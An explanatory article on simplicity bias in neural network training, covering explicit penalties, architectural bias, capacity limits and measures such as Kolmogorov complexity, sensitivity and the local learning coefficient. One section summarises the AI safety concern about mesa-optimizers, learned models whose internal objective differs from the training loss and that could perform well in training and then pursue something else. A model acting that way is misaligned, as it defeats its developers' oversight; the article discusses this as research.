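# Simplicity bias in machine learning: explicit penalties, architecture and capacity limits

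## What simplicity bias is and the three places it can enter training

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training process to select simple functions among those that fit the data. In machine learning, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples. A great many functions almost always match the examples equally well but differ on other inputs, and trained neural networks tend to arrive at the simple ones. A function is simple only by some stated measure, such as the length of its shortest description, and two measures can rank the same pair of functions differently. Researchers still disagree about where the tendency comes from.

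### A function on seven bits

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) use Boolean functions that map seven binary digits to one as a model of learning in general. An input such as 0110101 gives either 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, and each function is defined by its outputs on all of them, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such functions. They pick one function as the target, show the learner its outputs (called labels) on 64 of the inputs (the training set), and ask for the labels on the other 64 (the test set).

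The visible labels fix half of the column and leave the other half open, so $2^{64}$ functions, about 18 billion billion, agree with every label in the training set. On any given test input, half of these functions return 0 and half return 1, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance. Only about 83 million of them, roughly one in 220 billion, make six mistakes or fewer on the test set. The labels alone therefore can't explain why a learner would reliably find one of these.

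Suppose every training label equals the first digit of its input. The rule "copy the first digit" fits the training set. So does "copy the first digit on these 64 inputs, and on the rest return the following 64 digits", followed by any list of 64 digits. For most lists, the second rule takes longer to state because it has to include the whole list. A learner with a simplicity bias, measured here by description length, learns the shorter rule.

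Whether a preference for simple functions helps depends on the target. For every target on which a learner gets a test input right, there is another target with the same training labels on which it gets that input wrong. Averaged over all targets, no learner beats any other, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise describes a built-in preference as an advantage or a handicap depending on the truth. A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions people want to learn are mostly simple. This is plausible for real problems, but it is a claim about the world rather than about learning.

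### Networks, training and error

A neural network is one way to search through such a set of functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, built one for the seven-bit case, with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights and constants are the network's 2,001 parameters, with 320 in the first hidden layer, 1,640 in the second and 41 at the output.

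Setting all 2,001 parameters determines the function the network computes. Valle Pérez and his co-authors use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the parameters to the resulting function. Many settings lead to the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs.

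Training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent does the same using a small random batch of examples at each step.

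The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training set, and the test error is the share on the test set. A network generalizes if its test error is low, and it interpolates the data if its training error is zero. With 2,001 parameters for 64 examples, the seven-bit network is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that it can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so its size rules out very few of them.

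Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias that favours simple functions.

### Why a paper on AI safety took up the question

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) divided simplicity bias into three sources in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to know when a trained model would itself be an optimizer, not why networks generalize. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Evan Hubinger, the first author, called this definition "very mechanistic" on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). It depends on what happens inside a system, not on what the system's behaviour achieves. A bottle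 cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition because it runs no search. The person who designed it is the optimizer.

Gradient descent does meet the definition, since it searches through parameter settings for ones with a low loss. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer. A policy is the rule a model uses to turn each situation into an output or an action. In the seven-bit case, the policy is the function. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches over options according to some internal objective ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). On the paper's account, most learned models need not be mesa-optimizers. An image classifier, for example, can have a very low error without doing any search.

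Hubinger and colleagues inferred that a stronger bias toward simple solutions makes training more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for outputs that serve an internal objective. Storing the right output for every situation takes a lot of space, whereas a model that stores a search procedure and an objective can work out each output when it is needed. They worried about mesa-optimizers because the internal objective need not match the loss, so a model could do well throughout training and then competently pursue something else in a new environment. They described the work as speculative, and the inference from compression to search needs a separate argument.

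### The three routes

Section 2.2 of the paper describes features of the training process that might make a mesa-optimizer more or less likely. One is simplicity bias, which the paper describes as likely in almost every base optimizer.

The paper starts with model size, which sets a hard limit on how complex a function a model can represent. Training that selects for performance will therefore "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from the available capacity, which favours relatively compressed policies. The paper then gives "two basic ways" in which simplicity bias can arise. One is an explicit penalty, which can come from regularizing the parameters or from "architectural constraints such as weight-sharing or sparse connections". The other is an implicit bias from the model's architecture. The paper cites Valle Pérez et al. as showing that networks are more likely to fit a simple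 function to the training data even without regularization.

The three routes act on different parts of the training problem, and a formula helps to keep them apart. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, write training as the search for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x_i,\,t_i)\in\mathcal{D}} E\big(f_w(x_i),\,t_i\big) + R .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $f_w$ is the function the network computes with weights $w$, and $E$ measures the mismatch between its output and the label $t_i$. The regularization term $R$ may depend on anything except the labels.

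An explicit penalty is a choice of $R$, so it acts on the objective. The most familiar one is weight decay, which sets $R = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ and so penalizes large weights with a strength $\lambda$ that the designer picks. If two settings of the weights fit the labels equally well, they have the same $E$, and the penalty favors the one with the smaller $\lVert w\rVert$.

The implicit route requires no simplicity term in the loss. It works through the number of parameter settings that produce each function. Suppose one parameter setting in a thousand produces one function, and one in a billion produces another. A search of parameter space that favored neither function would find the first a million times as often. If the functions produced by more settings also tend to be simpler, the network has a simplicity bias before training.

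A capacity limit restricts which functions a model can compute. If a model's parameters could hold only 20 bits of information, it could compute at most $2^{20}$ functions, about a million. The chance that any of them matches 64 random labels is at most one in $2^{44}$, so the model cannot memorize arbitrary labels. It can fit the training set only if the labels follow a pattern that one of its functions captures. If no function fits every label, the lowest loss comes from the function that best captures the labels within 20 bits. This is a concrete version of "squeezing out". Every function the model can compute is simple in the sense that 20 bits are enough to specify it once the architecture is known.

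It also follows that a capacity limit can't favor simple functions when the model has enough capacity to express complex ones too. The seven-bit network can express nearly every function on its inputs, so if it does learn simple ones, limited capacity isn't the reason. In the 2019 argument, a small model puts pressure on training to compress, but a large one can implement a wider range of algorithms, which Hubinger and colleagues thought more likely to include a mesa-optimizer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a later statement of the idea, keeps explicit regularization and the bias that remains without it, but proposes that this bias grows stronger as models get bigger. That would be unexpected if the bias came from a shortage of capacity.

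### Where weight-sharing belongs

Weight-sharing means that a network uses one trainable number in several places, as convolutional networks do when they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Kukačka and colleagues classify it as part of the architecture, since it is a feature of how the network is built. Hubinger and his co-authors list it as a kind of explicit penalty, separate from the bias due to architecture, even though they also call it an architectural constraint.

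If each first-layer unit in the seven-bit network must apply a single shared weight to all seven digits, the output can depend only on how many of the digits are 1. There are eight possible counts, from zero to seven, so the network can compute at most $2^8 = 256$ functions, where before it could compute almost all $3 \times 10^{38}$. It still has 1,761 parameters, and the loss has no added penalty. Like a capacity limit, the constraint acts by shrinking the set of functions the network can compute.

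But a penalty can have much the same effect. The seven weights stay free, and the loss gains a term that grows with the differences among them. Every function stays available, and settings with equal weights incur no penalty. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes how to do this for convolutional networks by starting from a fully connected network and penalizing both the weights that a convolutional network would lack and the distance between those it would share. He calls the hard version a restriction bias and the penalized version a soft inductive bias, which he thinks is generally preferable because data often respect a symmetry only approximately. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) likewise turns weight sharing into a penalty term. The taxonomy of Kukačka and his co-authors lists "soft weight-sharing", which pushes weights into groups of similar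 values, among the regularization terms, separately from hard weight sharing.

So the 2019 grouping is defensible if "explicit" means that a designer added the preference on purpose. Explicit regularization then includes both penalties and constraints. Architectural bias is the preference, present before training, for functions that more parameter settings produce, whether or not anyone intended it. The grouping cannot sort the sources by mechanism, because a hard constraint and a penalty act on different parts of the problem even when they favour the same functions.

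### The missing optimizer

The other, larger gap is that the 2019 list has no entry for optimizer bias, the preference for some functions that gradient descent may add to the architecture's own. Gradient descent starts somewhere, follows the slope of the loss and stops, rather than drawing at random from the parameter settings that fit the data, so the path it takes could favour some functions over others. Two years earlier, Kukačka and colleagues had given optimization its own category, with separate headings for how training starts, how it updates the weights and when it stops. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* also allows that hypotheses and learning algorithms may each have their own inductive biases.

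The omission comes partly from how Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base optimizer". In this part of the paper it covers both the learning algorithm and the model architecture, so a bias of either counts as a bias of the base optimizer. They discuss the path of training under the heading of reachability, where they ask whether a search that makes small improvements could reach a mesa-optimizer, but they do not treat that path as a source of simplicity.

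The work cited in the 2019 paper also points toward the architecture. In it, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent is not the fundamental reason networks generalize, and they locate the main bias in the parameter-function map. Other researchers give the optimizer more credit. The 2019 paper's claim that networks are more likely to fit a simple function even without regularization would be true in either case.

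## Ways to measure how simple a network's function is

Some measures of simplicity apply to a function, some to a single setting of the parameters, and some to a region of parameter space. Two networks that compute the same function can still differ widely in their parameters and in the regions around those parameters.

### Program length and compressed length

List the outputs of a seven-bit function in a fixed order of the inputs and the result is a string of 128 zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it,

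$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the number of bits in the program $p$. The function "copy the first digit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a short loop can print. No string needs many more than 128 bits, since a program can simply contain the string. Most strings need nearly that many. Fewer than $2^{118}$ programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the $2^{128}$ functions has a program that short.

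No algorithm can compute $K_U$ for every string, so researchers use a compressor as a stand-in. Mingard and colleagues use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the pieces in a string when it is split by a rule that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The rule goes through the string from left to right and ends a piece at the first symbol that stops it from being a copy of a stretch that began earlier.

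For three-digit inputs, "copy the first digit" gives 00001111, which splits into three words, 0 | 0001 | 111. The first word is a new digit. The second copies that 0 three times and ends at the first 1, which is new. The third copies that 1 three times. Parity, which returns 1 when an odd number of digits are 1, gives 01101001, which splits into five words, 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.

On seven digits, copying still takes three words and parity takes 13. Each extra digit doubles the length of the parity string but adds only two words. A long random string of length $n$ has about $n/\log_2 n$ words, or about 18 at $n = 128$. The word count can be converted to bits by multiplying it by $\log_2 n$, which is roughly the number of bits needed to point to an earlier position.

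If a string has a short Lempel-Ziv description, it also has a short program that produces it, consisting of the description and a fixed decompressor. But a string with a long Lempel-Ziv description may still have a short program of another kind.

### Sensitivity, frequency and slope

The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input is the number of digits that would change the output if flipped individually. Its average over all inputs is 1 for "copy the first digit", 7 for parity, and about 3.5 for a random function.

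Fourier analysis gives another description of the same property. Write the outputs as $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 0 and 1. Any function of seven digits is then a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i},$$

where $S$ runs over the 128 subsets of the digits. Each term is the parity of the digits in $S$, and the size $|S|$ acts as a frequency, since a term that involves more digits changes sign more often. The squared coefficients add up to 1, and the average sensitivity equals $\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2$, the mean frequency. With real-valued inputs, sine waves take the place of the parities, and a function is simple in this sense if most of its weight is at low frequencies.

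For networks with real-valued inputs, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, measure how steeply the outputs change around the data. They define geometric complexity as

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert \nabla_x f_\theta(x) \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $D$ is a dataset and $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of outputs before any final activation. The squared norm is the sum of the squared slopes of each output with respect to each input. The geometric complexity of a constant function is zero, and that of a linear function $Ax + b$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, whatever the dataset. For other functions it depends on the dataset, and it can be low even if the function varies greatly where there is no data. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they strengthened several quite different penalties, including one on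 the size of the weights, and they propose it as a common scale for comparing these penalties.

Geometric complexity measures a network's real-valued function rather than its classifications, so multiplying every output by ten multiplies the measure by 100 without changing the predicted classes. It can also miss sharp changes between data points. Suppose a network computes parity by outputting at least $+1$ on odd inputs and at most $-1$ on even ones. Its output must change by at least 2 between neighbouring inputs, but if the network is flat around each input and steep in between, its geometric complexity is zero.

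### Norm, rank and the number of weights

The norm of a parameter setting, $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, can differ between settings that compute the same function. In a network whose hidden units replace negative results with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this raises their contribution to the squared norm from 2 to 100.01. Taking the smallest norm among all settings that compute a function removes this ambiguity, but the result still depends on the architecture.

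The rank of a weight matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns but a rank of 10 can be stored as about 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Another measure is the number of weights that aren't zero.

Parity is simple by both measures. In the seven-bit network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, seven units in the first layer can give every digit a weight of 1, so that each receives the number of 1s in the input. Their constants are 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −6. One unit in the second layer adds their outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2, which gives 0 when the number of 1s is even and 1 when it is odd. Including one output weight and a threshold, this takes 64 non-zero parameters out of 2,001, and the first weight matrix has rank 1.

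The number of weights in a trained network can overstate how many degrees of freedom it uses. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They then found the directions in parameter space along which a small step changes the outputs most, and counted how many of these they needed to recover the student's performance to within a tolerance. Each added neuron brought 21 new parameters, but the count grew by 10.8 directions per neuron while the student was narrower than the teacher, and by 1.7 once it was at least as wide.

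Under pruning, which removes individual weights or whole neurons, the number of parameters that had to stay kept growing instead of levelling off. Matveev and colleagues infer that the redundancy lies in mixtures of many parameters, so removing them one at a time doesn't reach it. Their networks were small, and they did not retrain after pruning, though refitting the output layer closed much of the gap. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the number of directions also kept growing with width, so the levelling off may depend on how hard the task is relative to the network.

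### Volume and the local learning coefficient

The volume of a function is the share of parameter space that produces it. Mingard and colleagues write it as $P(f)$, the probability that the network computes $f$ when its parameters are drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize training. In bits, this is $-\log_2 P(f)$, so if one in a thousand random settings produces a function, its value is about 10 bits. The value also depends on the architecture and the distribution.

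With a loss that varies continuously, one instead measures the volume of parameters whose loss is close to a minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a minimum $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

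The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. When $m = 1$, the logarithmic factor disappears and halving the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the description needed to locate the region, so a small $\lambda$ means the parameters need little precision.

In a model with two parameters, if the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, so the second parameter has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. Lau and colleagues also give the example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes and has $\lambda = 1/4$.

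The definition comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. In a regular model, where each parameter setting gives different predictions and every direction in parameter space affects them, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. If the seven-bit network were regular, its coefficient would be 1,000.5 whatever function it had learned. In neural networks the coefficient can be much lower, and it can differ from one minimum to another.

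Unlike the norm, the coefficient doesn't change under a smooth, reversible change of parameters, so rescaling a hidden unit doesn't affect it. But it depends on the data distribution, the loss and the particular minimum, as well as the function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) embeds computer programs in a continuous parameter space and shows that two algorithms with the same predictions can have different local geometries.

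Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near the trained one and average how much the loss rises. Their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on them, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours settings with a low loss. In a simple solution, small disturbances raise the loss only a little.

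### The two-part code

A measure of simplicity doesn't by itself determine how much error to accept in return for a simpler function. The minimum description length principle puts both in the same unit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use it in the form of a two-part code. To send the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs, one first sends a model $p$ and then sends the labels encoded with that model. The total length is

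$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

and the principle selects the model with the smallest total. The first term is the number of bits for the model, and the second is the number of bits for the data given the model.

Suppose 60 of the 64 training labels in the seven-bit case equal the first digit and four do not. Listing the labels takes 64 bits. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label matching the first digit encodes each label that follows the rule in 0.15 bits and each exception in 3.32 bits, for a total of 22.4 bits. Using the model is shorter than listing the labels if describing the model takes no more than 41 bits. Only the number of bits needed to encode the labels grows with the dataset, so more data can justify a more complex model.

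Ideally, $L(p)$ would be the Kolmogorov complexity of the model. Prequential coding replaces it with something one can estimate. The sender and the receiver agree on a learning algorithm and send the labels one at a time. Before each label, both train the same model on the labels sent so far and use its prediction to encode the next. At the end, the receiver can train the final model $p_N$ without any further message. The bits spent beyond what the final model would have needed are an estimate of its description length:

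$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the model trained on the first $i - 1$ labels. The sum is the area between the curve and its final level on a plot of the loss on new examples against the amount of training data. If a learner is at chance for the first eight labels and certain of the right answer from then on, its model takes eight bits to encode.

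Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues train at a few dataset sizes, spaced exponentially, and use each model to encode the next block of labels. The estimate is useful only if the learner has had enough data to converge. It depends on the learner as well as the model. A model counts as simple if the learner can acquire it from few examples, and almost any model would count as simple for a learner with the right prior knowledge.

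### Does the learning coefficient track compression?

Volume and description length are related because a larger region needs fewer bits to locate. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to build a two-part code for neural networks. The sender chooses from a finite grid of models, and the grid gives shorter names to models that take up more parameter volume. A finer grid allows a closer fit to the data but makes the names longer. The best balance for $n$ examples is a tolerance proportional to $1/n$. Putting this into the volume law gives

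$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $R_n$ is the extra length compared with a code built from the true data distribution, and $O(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly.

They then compared the coefficient with how much models could be compressed in practice, using openly available Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every parameter to a grid of evenly spaced values and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer grids. Straight-line fits accounted for about 98 percent of the variation ($R^2 \approx 0.98$).

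This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The fits leave out some checkpoints. Within each model, the estimated coefficient mostly rises during training while the required grid gets finer, so any two quantities that both grow during training could give a similar plot. The estimates also depend on the sampling settings, and they are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, values that Urdshals and colleagues describe as unrealistic. The argument linking the coefficient to rounding is also less formal than the theorem, since it compares the volume of a grid cell with that of the low-loss region without showing that the cell fits inside the region.

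Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Models with higher coefficients could generally tolerate less reduction in the rank of their weight matrices, but this trend flattened late in training for the largest model. The curves for pruning attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, were too irregular to compare. The coefficient therefore tracks how coarsely one can round a Pythia model's parameters, at least over part of training, but it has not yet given a reliable limit on compression in general.

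Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect the coefficient to program length in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits produces an output that begins with $x$. The quantity $-\log M(x)$ acts as a code length based on all programs that could produce the data. They prove that, for a broad class of computable models, the code length of $n$ examples is at most the total loss of the best parameter setting on those examples, plus $\lambda \log n$ and the same smaller terms as in the formula for $R_n$. The bounded remainder includes the length of a program for the model. Since this is only an upper bound, a high coefficient doesn't show that the data lack a shorter description.

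### Cases on which the measures disagree

A function can be simple when measured by program length but complex when measured by sensitivity. Parity, for example, can be computed by a very short program that adds up the digits and returns 1 if the sum is odd. Yet it has the highest possible sensitivity, and all its Fourier weight lies on the one term that involves every digit.

A pseudorandom string can have high Lempel-Ziv complexity even though a short program generates it. For example, a function of 20 binary digits has $2^{20}$ outputs, about a million. A generator that takes a few thousand bits to write down can produce all of them, so the string of outputs has small Kolmogorov complexity. If the generator is good, the string has almost no long repeats, and Lempel-Ziv compression splits it into about as many words as it would a truly random string of the same length.

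A lookup table and a search routine can compute the same function but differ in size and speed. To decide whether a number below $2^{20}$ is prime, a table needs 1,048,576 bits but gives each answer in one step. A search routine needs only a few lines of code, but it tries every possible divisor up to the square root, which takes up to 1,022 divisions. Kolmogorov complexity counts only program length, so the search routine is simpler by that measure. With an added penalty on running time, the table could be simpler.

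Any measure that depends only on the function gives the table and the search routine the same value. To tell them apart, a measure has to look at the program, the parameters or the region around the parameters.

| Measure | Parity | Long pseudorandom string | Table and search routine for the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Simple | Simple | Same value, at most the length of the search routine |
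| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Between copying and random on seven digits, simple on many | Complex | Same value |
| Sensitivity, Fourier frequency | As complex as possible | Complex, near half the maximum | Same value |
| Geometric complexity | Depends on the slopes at the data | Depends on the slopes at the data | Can differ |
| Norm | Depends on the scaling of the weights | Depends on the scaling of the weights | Can differ |
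| Rank, non-zero weights | Simple in the network above | Simple only if the network implements the generator | Can differ |
| Volume $P(f)$ | Depends on the architecture | Depends on the architecture | Same value |
| Local learning coefficient | Depends on the minimum and the data | Depends on the minimum and the data | Can differ |
| Prequential code length | Simple if the learner finds the rule early | Simple if the learner finds the generator early | Complex for a learner that only stores a table |

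### The language of description

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine $U$, which acts as the programming language. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), for example, measures a program by the number of symbols times the number of states it uses on a chosen universal machine. Changing the language changes a string's complexity by only a limited amount, because one can put an interpreter for the old language in front of the old program. In Troiani and Murfet's definitions, the overhead of simulating a machine is exactly the length of its code.

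This limit is an additive constant that doesn't depend on the string. A 1,000-bit interpreter makes little difference for a million-bit string, but it is longer than a program that just prints the 128 outputs of a seven-bit function. For functions this small, the guarantee provides almost no information about which ones are simpler.

The choice of machine can make even a random-looking string simple. For any such string $s$ of 128 bits, we can design a machine that prints $s$ if its program begins with 0 and runs the rest of the program on $U$ if it begins with 1. On this machine $s$ has a complexity of one bit, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on $U$. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain $s$.

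The other function measures also depend on a language, through how the inputs are encoded or ordered. For example, we can replace the first of the seven digits with the parity of all seven, and keep the other six, without losing information. Parity then becomes "copy the first digit", so its sensitivity falls from 7 to 1, while the old "copy the first digit" becomes the parity of all seven new digits, and its sensitivity rises from 1 to 7. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order of the inputs, and shuffling them can make the copying function look random.

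A network architecture also defines a description language. Urdshals and colleagues say that their code gives shorter descriptions to hypotheses that are "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias", meaning those that occupy more volume in parameter space. By that measure, random parameters favour simple functions by definition. An experiment could refute the claim only if the measure of simplicity were independent of the network, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity with a fixed input order.

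## Explicit penalties and constraints

A penalty on the weights also defines a description language. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that one picks before seeing any data. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome with probability $p$, so a prior gives every weight a code length. Suppose the prior is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the sender rounds each weight to a multiple of a small step $\delta$. A weight $w$ then takes about

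$$\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + \log_2 \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta}$$

bits. The second term is the same for every weight, so it has no effect on which setting of the weights gets the shortest code. Add the bits for $n$ labels, as in the two-part code, and rescale the total by $\ln 2 / n$. Apart from a constant, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;+\; \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

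This is the usual loss plus weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, with strength $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma^2)$. For a fixed prior, the penalty therefore weakens as the dataset grows.

A Laplace prior, $p(w) = \frac{1}{2b}e^{-|w|/b}$, has a sharper peak at zero and thicker tails than a Gaussian. Its code length is $|w|/(b\ln 2)$ bits plus a constant, which gives the L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. With $\sigma = b = 1$, moving a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.72 bits under the Gaussian code and 1.44 under the Laplace code. Moving it from 0 to 3 adds 6.5 bits under the Gaussian code and 4.3 under the Laplace code.

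L1 and L2 penalties treat small weights differently. Suppose the loss for a single weight is $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, so the data favour the value $a$. Adding the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ moves the best value to $a/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $a$ is. Adding the L1 penalty $\lambda|w|$ instead moves the best value from $a$ toward zero by $\lambda$, or to exactly zero if $|a| \le \lambda$. L1 therefore removes connections that improve the fit only slightly, while L2 shrinks them.

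Neither code describes a network compactly in absolute terms. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the Gaussian code uses 11.3 bits for a weight of zero. The 2,001 parameters of the seven-bit network would take more than 22,000 bits even if all of them were zero, compared with 128 bits for a plain list of the function's outputs.

### What weight decay does to a product of matrices

If a network uses two weights $a$ and $b$ only through their product $ab$, an L2 penalty on the weights acts as an L1 penalty on the product. This is because $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2|ab|$, with equality when $|a| = |b|$, so the smallest L2 penalty for a given product is $2|ab|$.

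The same holds for matrices. Any matrix $M$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The numbers on its diagonal, the singular values, are the factors by which $M$ stretches space in different directions. The rank equals the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm $\lVert M \rVert_*$ is their sum. If $M = AB$, then

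$$\lVert M \rVert_* = \operatorname{tr}(U^\top A B V) \;\le\; \lVert A \rVert\,\lVert B \rVert \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2\big),$$

where $\lVert A \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second is the one for two numbers. Both become equalities for $A = U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $B = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$, so the smallest sum of squared norms for a given product is exactly $2\lVert M \rVert_*$. Since this is an L1 penalty on the singular values, it tends to remove the weak ones, which lowers the rank.

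For example, suppose a model has to fill in a 2-by-2 table, and the training data fix three entries:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the four entries are themselves the weights, the L2 penalty is $3 + x^2$, and the best choice is $x = 0$. If the model instead computes the table as a product of two 2-by-2 matrices, the penalty is twice the nuclear norm. The squares of the two singular values add up to $3 + x^2$ and their product is $|x - 1|$, so

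$$\lVert M \rVert_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2|x-1| .$$

This is smallest at $x = 1$, where the two rows are equal and the rank is 1. The penalty there is 4, compared with 4.47 at $x = 0$. With the same penalty and data, one architecture therefore continues the pattern and the other fills in a zero.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain such products. An attention head selects which positions in the text to read from by comparing "queries" with "keys", and the comparison depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay substantially lowered the rank of this product, even when each training example was used only once. They also found that the lower rank can harm language models, and that setting the decay in attention layers separately from the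 rest can help.

### Whether a small norm means a short description

A small weight can hold a lot of information. A weight between 0 and 1 adds less than 1 to the squared norm, but its binary digits could encode an entire training set. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, call this "smuggling" and propose penalizing the number of bits needed to encode the network instead of the size of its weights. They write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is short (1/10) and 0.02234 is long (1117/50,000). Under a Gaussian code, 0.02234 would be the shorter of the two because it is closer to zero.

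They compared this penalty with L1, L2 and no penalty on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Strings in $a^nb^n$ are runs of a's followed by equally many b's. Strings in Dyck-2 consist of correctly matched parentheses and brackets, and Toy English is a tiny fragment of English with relative clauses. For each language they had a small "golden" recurrent network, which reads a string symbol by symbol and predicts the next symbol with the correct probabilities. They placed this network in the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps those with better scores. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the search would keep a correct solution under each objective, rather than whether it could find one.

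The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's loss on the test strings exceeded the best possible loss. The search could change either the whole network or only its weights and constants.

| Language and what could change | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$, whole network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| $a^nb^n$, weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
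| Dyck-2, whole network | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Dyck-2, weights only | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Toy English, whole network | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Toy English, weights only | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

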